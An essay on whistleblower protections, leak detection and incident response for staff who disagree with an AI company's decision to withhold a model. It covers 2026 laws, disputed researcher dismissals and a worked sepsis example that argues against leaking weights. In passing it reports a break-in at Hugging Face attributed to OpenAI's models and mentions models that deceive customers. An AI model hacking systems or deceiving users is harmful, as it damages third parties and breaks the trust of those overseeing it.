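In 2024 OpenAI asked a departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, to sign a promise never to criticise the company. He refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had given him little protection.

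Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" that June. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. VentureBeat printed the letter in full. Its signatories asked AI companies to:

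- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) also quotes that last condition. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, so even their proposals would not excuse a leak of weights. But if companies applied the first three proposals to every opinion about risk, someone who wants a model released could use them just as well as someone who wants it stopped.

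### The law in late 2026

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 |
| EU whistleblower directive, as extended by the AI Act | Extended to the AI Act from August 2, 2026 | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act |
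| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed in May 2025; still pending in August 2026 | Employees and contractors | Law-breaking, serious dangers from AI, and security weaknesses |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | In force since 2016 | Anyone accused of disclosing a trade secret | Suspected law-breaking, in confidence |

California's SB 53 lets the employees it covers report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. A danger counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report each month on the investigation.

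The definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who could see a problem. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened its safeguards. Contractors do not qualify, and an engineer who looks after storage may not either. Anyone not covered has to rely on older laws, which mostly protect reports of law-breaking.

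SB 53 may not last in its present form. A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Stan reported in September that a Senate draft would also override them (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Whether SB 53 would keep its whistleblower protections depends on the final wording of any federal law.

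The EU directive covers more people. They may report directly to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential channel for them in November 2025. They may go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The directive protects them from liability only if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, and publishing an entire model would rarely meet that condition. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so an engineer employed in San Francisco can't count on it.

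The proposed US act would fill the gap described in the 2024 letter, because it would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers even when nobody had broken a law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, so it would protect an employee who warned that too many colleagues could copy the weights. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before passing them.

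People who take company information outside can face legal action under trade secret law, but the law grants immunity for some disclosures. A person may give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or include it in a court filing under seal. The immunity does not cover breaking into files to get the information. Someone who posts weights online meets none of its conditions, and prosecutors do bring charges over stolen AI secrets, as in the case of Linwei Ding, who was convicted.

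### What the law offers someone who wants the model released

These laws offer very little to someone who thinks a pause is harmful. None of them requires a company to release a model, and SB 53 covers harm that a model might cause, not harm it might have prevented.

California's attorney general, to whom SB 53 directs whistleblowers, is also unlikely to press OpenAI to release a model sooner. The attorney general sued the company in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

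A dissenter has more protection if the pause involves a suspected offence. SB 53 forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a safety researcher had evidence that executives invented a danger to hide a chip shortage, reporting that evidence to the attorney general could be protected whistleblowing.

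Antitrust law may also protect whistleblowers if rival companies secretly agree to hold back their models. A 2020 federal law protects employees and contractors who report a suspected criminal antitrust violation to the federal government or their managers. A genuine safety agreement probably would not be a crime, but the person reporting it needs only a reasonable belief that it is.

US labour law separately protects most staff below management when they act together over pay and conditions, so engineers who jointly object to losing their launch bonuses are probably safer than a single engineer who writes that the pause is foolish.

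### The October 2026 dismissals

The best-known recent dispute over disclosure is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on October 1, 2026. The researchers wanted more safety, and the dispute was over information, not weights. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

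OpenAI says an investigation found a pattern of misconduct. The company told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that all three fired researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed with their safety recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

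Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood was working with METR on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company suspected a leak of model designs. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which may have made managers more suspicious of staff.

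The researchers deny wrongdoing, and their accounts differ. Balesni says OpenAI accused him on his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he never shared the company's intellectual property, and the three researchers' joint letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Korbak says talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He also described a security guard taking his badge and walking him out, Forlini reports.

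Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, and that no one outside the company was involved. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) noted on October 11 that OpenAI had not disclosed what information it meant, and found no report of an outside review of either side's account. Both sides could be partly right, because a person whose job is to talk to an auditor can still send the auditor something they should not. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on October 29 to explain what the three researchers had shared and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked its chief executive to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

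SB 53 might not have helped Balesni and Korbak even if everything they say is true, because it protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to an outside research group.

### Whether punishment deters leaks

A company has good reasons to punish some disclosures. Details of a model's design can help rivals, and an outsider who receives them may pass them on. Managers may also fear that overlooking small breaches will make larger ones seem normal.

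But dismissing people who talk to outside experts is a poor way to deter a leak of weights. It mainly frightens people who act under their own names or through contacts their employer knows about, since someone who plans to post a model anonymously expects not to be caught. Cesare Beccaria, an eighteenth-century Italian jurist, pointed out that if two offences of unequal harm carry the same penalty, people have no reason to choose the lesser one. The penalties here are not equal, because a leak of weights can also lead to prison, but a company controls only dismissal.

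Punishing staff who raise concerns through official channels may encourage others to leak, as a related case from the intelligence agencies suggests. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, took complaints about surveillance and waste to his managers, the Defense Department's inspector general and congressional staff. He later spoke to a newspaper reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. Their case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Edward Snowden has said that there would have been no Snowden without Drake. Snowden has an interest in claiming he had no alternative, and one case proves little, but an engineer who has watched colleagues lose their jobs might well reason the same way.

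The effect on staff who want a model released is less certain. They have little reason to confide in METR, so OpenAI's dismissals did not close a channel they were using. But they may have noticed that Korbak posted, three weeks before losing his job, that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) found no reporting that linked the researchers' public comments to their dismissal, but colleagues could easily infer a link.

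OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers. thezvi stressed in *OpenAI #8* that this is only one side of the story.

A company can protect its secrets and still let staff raise concerns outside it, which is safer than leaking weights. It can list the outside organisations that staff may talk to, say what they may share, and name someone who will rule on doubtful cases within a day. Before dismissing anyone for a disclosure, it can give written reasons and allow an appeal to an independent person. It can treat an honest mistake with a memo as a disciplinary matter, and any attempt to copy weights as grounds for dismissal and a report to the police. These rules will slow some safety work and will not stop someone who is willing to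 break them.

### Channels for people who want release

A company's hotline for reporting danger is of little use to someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. That person needs a way to challenge the pause.

A company could let staff send written dissent to its board. The US State Department has had a similar channel since 1971. Diplomats can send a message to the department's leaders, who owe them a substantive reply. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, so the channel also serves people who think their superiors are too cautious. The policy did not change, and the memo reached the press within days. The company should pass dissent to the board unedited and answer within a month, and staff should leave out anything that would be dangerous if published.

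At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a technical decision can ask for a panel to review it and can nominate candidates for one of the seats. An AI company could set up a similar panel of outside reviewers and let the dissenting employee nominate one of them.

**A regulator.** Bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI can test a withheld model, if the company agrees, and compare it with what rivals have already released. Officials can also influence a company's decisions without testing its models. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and outside experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's restructuring, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Fortune reported that several of the same people had also joined a court brief against it. In May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced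 that its nonprofit would keep control. The former employees were one of several influences on that decision.

Much of the case against a pause rests on public facts, such as how close open-weight models are to the best closed ones. An employee can write about those facts without describing the withheld model. The company should confirm in writing that employees may do this, even when the article embarrasses the company.

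A public resignation can have a large effect. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said his departure was a large part of the motive for a bipartisan Senate bill. But Coxon was asking for more caution at a time of public alarm. Someone who resigned because a company was too careful would probably get less sympathy, though a rival might quickly offer them a job. Staff can freely resign in public only if they keep their vested shares and do not have to promise silence.

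### A researcher who thinks the model would save lives

Suppose a company withholds a model for six months because it could help people design dangerous viruses. A researcher at the company discovers that the model also detects sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, hours earlier than doctors do. The researcher estimates that it would save 2,000 lives a month if hospitals everywhere used it, or 12,000 during the pause, and considers publishing the weights.

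All the figures here are invented. The table assumes that:

- supervised access through an API would bring half of the benefit, because hospitals need time to set it up, and would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people;
- only 5% of the benefit would follow a leak, because few hospitals would treat patients with a stolen model that no regulator had approved;
- a leak would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack.

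| Option | Lives saved during the pause | Expected deaths from attacks | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model completely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give hospitals supervised access | 6,000 | 10 | 5,990 |
| Leak the weights | 600 | 1,000 | −400 |

The result depends heavily on how many hospitals would use a leaked model. A leak would do better than withholding the model completely if it brought more than about 8% of the full benefit, and better than supervised access if it brought more than 58%. The chance of an attack matters just as much, and the researcher, who works on sepsis, has little idea what it is. If it were 1 in 100, a leak would need to bring 83% of the benefit to match withholding the model completely.

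So the researcher should ask for hospital access, not publication. They send the board a two-page letter with the sepsis results attached, proposing a trial at 20 hospitals with a filter that blocks questions about viruses. If the board refuses, they ask for an independent panel to read both the sepsis results and the virus tests.

If the panel fails too, the researcher could approach the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software. They should see a lawyer first. The company has probably broken no law, so the immunity for confidential reports probably would not apply. The researcher would then have to leave out trade secrets or get permission to share them. They can also make the case in public using results from models already on sale.

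The researcher might save the most lives by resigning and building the sepsis tool at a hospital or another company, without taking any files. Detecting sepsis does not require the ability to design viruses, and a publicly available model may detect it nearly as well as the withheld one.

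## Spotting a leak and responding to it

No employer has a reliable way to tell beforehand which employee will leak. Few cases are known, partly because companies that discover a disloyal insider often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Delaney and colleagues list personal grievances, misguided ideology and work for a foreign government as motives, and people with such different motives may share no warning sign. Someone who publishes a model on principle needs to copy it only once, which gives colleagues fewer chances to notice than a spy who takes documents for years.

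Companies use software that looks for unusual behaviour, such as large downloads or attempts to open files unrelated to a person's job. This can catch a leak in progress, but most of the people it flags will be innocent.

### Why most flagged people are innocent

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, one of whom is planning a leak, and an alarm that flags 90% of leakers and 1% of everyone else. The alarm will flag about 20 innocent people and probably the leaker, so a flagged person has only about a 4% chance of being the leaker. In practice the chance is lower, because the company doesn't know whether it has a leaker at all. The table applies the same error rates to other groups.

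| Who is monitored | Leakers among them | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a leaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 staff | One | About 20 | 4% |
| 2,000 staff | A 1 in 50 chance of one | About 20 | 0.1% |
| 20 people who can copy the weights | One | 0.2 on average | 83% |
| 20 people who can copy the weights | A 1 in 50 chance of one | 0.2 on average | 8% |

Lie detectors have the same problem. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, nearly 1,600 loyal employees would also fail it. The other two spies would pass, as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames did twice while spying for Moscow.

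Research on detecting insiders tends to make alarms look better than they are. Companies seldom share real logs, so many researchers test their methods on simulated logs from CERT, the cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon. One widely used version has 1,000 imaginary employees, 70 of them malicious. If the alarm in the example were used on that version, about 87% of the people it flagged would be malicious. In another version, with five malicious employees among 4,000, the figure would be about 10%. So a method that scores well in a study can still be nearly useless for finding one leaker among thousands.

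The most effective way to improve detection is to watch fewer people more closely, which is another reason to cut the number who can copy the weights. A company can also plant decoys, such as a file that looks like a checkpoint but that nobody needs for their work, and set an alarm to go off when the file is copied. Few people have an innocent reason to copy it, though a backup program or a curious engineer might still cause a false alarm.

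### What an alarm should trigger

When an alarm flags a transfer, security staff can hold it, check where the data is going, and ask the sender and approver to explain. Many insider incidents are honest mistakes, so it is best to start with an ordinary question. If each check takes 15 minutes, 20 false alarms take five hours. If nobody can explain the transfer, the company has evidence about a specific act and can suspend the sender's access while it investigates.

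An alarm alone doesn't justify suspending someone or searching their phone, and opposition to the pause is even weaker evidence. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 staff oppose the pause, and each of them is five times as likely to leak as a colleague who supports it. If one person leaked the model, the chance that it was any particular opponent is only about 1 in 720. A company that treated all 400 as suspects would be unfair to at least 399 of them.

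The company should also test how well it detects leaks. Delaney and colleagues recommend security tests in which the attacker has an insider's access, including some in which a foreign intelligence service helps. A trusted employee could try to take a harmless file as large as the model out of the company, to see whether anyone notices and how quickly. Delaney and colleagues also want companies to tell regulators in confidence how many people their insider-risk programmes flag. A regulator could then ask, for example, why a company had flagged 300 people and found nothing.

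### Tracing a leaked copy

A company can make a leak easier to trace by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of the weights. Software changes many of the weights in a secret pattern, by amounts too small to affect the model's answers, and the company records who received which pattern. If a copy appears online, the company can check it for these patterns. Mistral had watermarked the copy that leaked as Miqu.

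Developers can also train a model to give a distinctive answer to a secret question. They can then recognise a leaked copy without seeing its weights, even if somebody offers it only through an API.

A mark identifies the copy that leaked, but not necessarily the person who leaked it. If 15 researchers share one copy on a secure server, the mark shows only which server the files came from. The leaker may also have used a colleague's account. Investigators therefore need separate evidence, such as a record of the transfer, before they accuse anyone. Further training can make a mark unreadable, so the lack of a readable mark doesn't clear anyone.

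Marks probably deter leaks best if staff know the marks exist but not how they work. Marks can also protect innocent staff by narrowing suspicion from hundreds of people to a few.

Once copies spread, tracing can help convict the leaker and close the security gap they used, but it can't bring the weights back. It also can't show who later used the model in an attack, because everyone who downloads the same file gets the same mark.

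### The first hours and days

No employee is known to have leaked a withheld model in protest, so the order of steps below is based on other leaks and on ordinary practice after a security breach.

The company first has to confirm that the leak is real, because anyone can put a famous model's name on a file. The file may contain malware, so an engineer can download it to an isolated computer and compare its hash with that of the original. A match confirms the leak. If the hashes differ, the file could still be a compressed copy, so the engineer should also compare a sample of the weights and the model's answers to some unusual questions.

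The company should stop further copying before it knows whether the report is true. It can suspend all access to the weights, cut the outgoing connections of the servers that hold them, and ask partners to do the same. It should include its other models, since the leaker may have been copying those too. The company loses perhaps a day of research if the report is false, but if it is true, even a short delay could let the model spread. Meta closed LLaMA's download link within two hours and was still too late. Suspending everyone's access also means nobody has to guess the culprit in the first hour.

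Engineers rushing to secure a server can destroy evidence, for example by wiping it. Before they change anything, somebody should save the access logs, the approvals for recent transfers and the contents of the server's memory. Security staff are insiders too, so an outside firm should hold a second copy that nobody at the company can alter. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

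The company should tell the government the same day, along with the people who will have to defend against the model. If the model can break into computer systems, the company probably has a list of flaws the model found in tests. Anyone with the weights could find the same flaws, so the software's makers need that list immediately, and other defenders need supervised access to the model. If the danger is biological, health agencies and companies that make DNA to order need to know what to watch for.

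The company should tell staff about the leak within hours and ask them not to download the files or share links to them. Deciding when to tell the public is harder. While few people know where the files are, an announcement helps criminals find them, so waiting a day may be worthwhile if software makers are using the time to fix flaws. Once the files are easy to find, further delay mainly protects the company's reputation.

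The company may not control when the news comes out. Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16, 2026, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's statement left open, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how quickly it alerted the people affected. A company can decide before any leak who will answer such questions.

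Takedown requests come last because they achieve the least. They can keep the model off the best-known websites, but the developer should expect copies to survive, as they did after Meta's requests. It may be more useful to ask cloud companies to refuse to run the model, and to tell them how to recognise it, because many people who download the weights would have to rent a server to run them. This would not stop anyone who owns suitable hardware or disguises the files.

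### What the company has to report

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a company report a leak that has hurt nobody? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Apparently not | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Apparently not | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; signing is optional | Yes | 5 days for the first report |
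| US FRONTIER Act | Proposed in July 2026 | Yes | 72 hours |

*California SB 53* (2025) has a large gap because it treats unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, as a "critical safety incident" only if death or bodily injury results. The developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, that rule also covers only critical safety incidents. A company whose hacking model had appeared online that morning might therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone until somebody was hurt.

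The law has already failed to cover one serious incident. Mission Local's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported that, according to the state, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for reporting. Arnold and Llerena argue that companies should have to report the theft of a model even if nobody has been harmed. They add that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way as California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's shorter reporting deadline, but that deadline doesn't apply to leaks that companies don't have to report.

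The EU code is stricter. A company that has signed it must report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of weights. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, and the company can state what it does not yet know. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, even if copies of the weights are still online.

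If the leaked model then contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report it, compared with ten days for a death.

It is slightly unclear how the code applies when an employee leaks a withheld model. The code defines the removal of weights as access or transfer by the model or "an unauthorised actor", and an engineer may have had permission to handle the files. But the code's definition of insider threats includes disgruntled employees and accidental leaks, so a company would be unwise to rely on that wording. The model may also never have been on sale in Europe, and Delaney and colleagues note that the AI Act does not specify whether it covers a company's internal use. A company that is unsure should report anyway, since a short report takes little effort.

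Companies that have not signed the code must still comply with the AI Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that they may do so in other ways and that the European Commission's enforcement powers would begin on August 2, 2026.

American rules may become stricter. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House on July 23, would require a report within 72 hours of any unauthorised access to weights. It would also override the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Saxena (2026) reported on September 17, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed wider incident reporting and a power to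 order emergency shutdowns.

The *Congress moves at tech pace* post welcomes a similar power in the federal bill, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could make a developer switch off its own servers, but it would do little about copies on private computers.

### Which reasons for the pause survive

A leak does not settle whether the pause should end, because companies pause for several reasons and a leak defeats only some of them.

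| Reason for the pause | After the weights become public |
|---|---|
| To keep the model from criminals and hostile states | Mostly fails, since anyone with the right hardware can run it |
| To stop rivals from learning from the model | Fails |
| To give defenders time to prepare | Mostly fails, and defenders need access to the model at once |
| To protect customers from a model that deceives them | Survives, because selling the model would still expose them to it |
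| To avoid training a stronger successor | Survives, and becomes more important |

The last reason matters more after a leak, because the leak shows that the company could not protect its weights. A stronger model on the same servers could leak in the same way. The company should therefore not train a successor until it knows how the leak happened and an outside tester has confirmed that the weakness is fixed.

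After a leak, defenders can start with the leaked model, which is as capable as the attackers' copy. The best argument for resuming training is that the world now needs the successor to defend itself. This could be right if the successor were much better at repairing software than at attacking it. But training it would take time, and if it leaked too, defenders would face a stronger threat.

The company also has to decide what to do with the leaked model. Giving defenders supervised access is easy to justify because attackers already have the weights. Selling wider access through an API with safeguards may be reasonable if the company withheld the model only to keep it from criminals. Officially publishing the weights would still add some danger, because lawful companies would then offer the model cheaply to people who could not have run it themselves.

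### If the leak gives the leaker what they wanted

Ending the pause after a leak could encourage another leak. Staff would learn that one person can overrule the company, and some who had held back might decide that leaking was worth the risk. As in the worked example of the unilateralist's curse, even a small drop in insiders' reluctance to leak could sharply raise the chance that someone does so when the company next withholds a model.

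A promise not to resume training early, even after a leak, would deter staff who are impatient with the pause more than staff who believe in open weights. The company can keep training on hold after a leak, so leaking wouldn't get impatient staff what they want. Someone who believes the model should be public has succeeded as soon as enough people download it, whatever the company does next.

After a leak, the company can decide which restrictions to keep by asking what it would do if a rival had lawfully published an equally capable model. If it would have put its own model on sale, it can do so after the leak too, though it might wait for a review date set before the leak. The leak is no reason to restart training that the company would have kept on hold after a rival's release. Keeping every restriction just to spite the leaker would be a mistake, because hospitals and software makers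 would go without a useful tool while criminals kept the leaked copy.

Staff need to know this policy before the pause begins, since it cannot deter someone who has not heard of it. The policy should also limit how long a leak can extend the halt in training. Otherwise anyone who wanted AI development to stop, or a rival with someone inside the company, would have a reason to cause a leak. The company could promise a decision within 60 days, by which time it should know how the weights got out.
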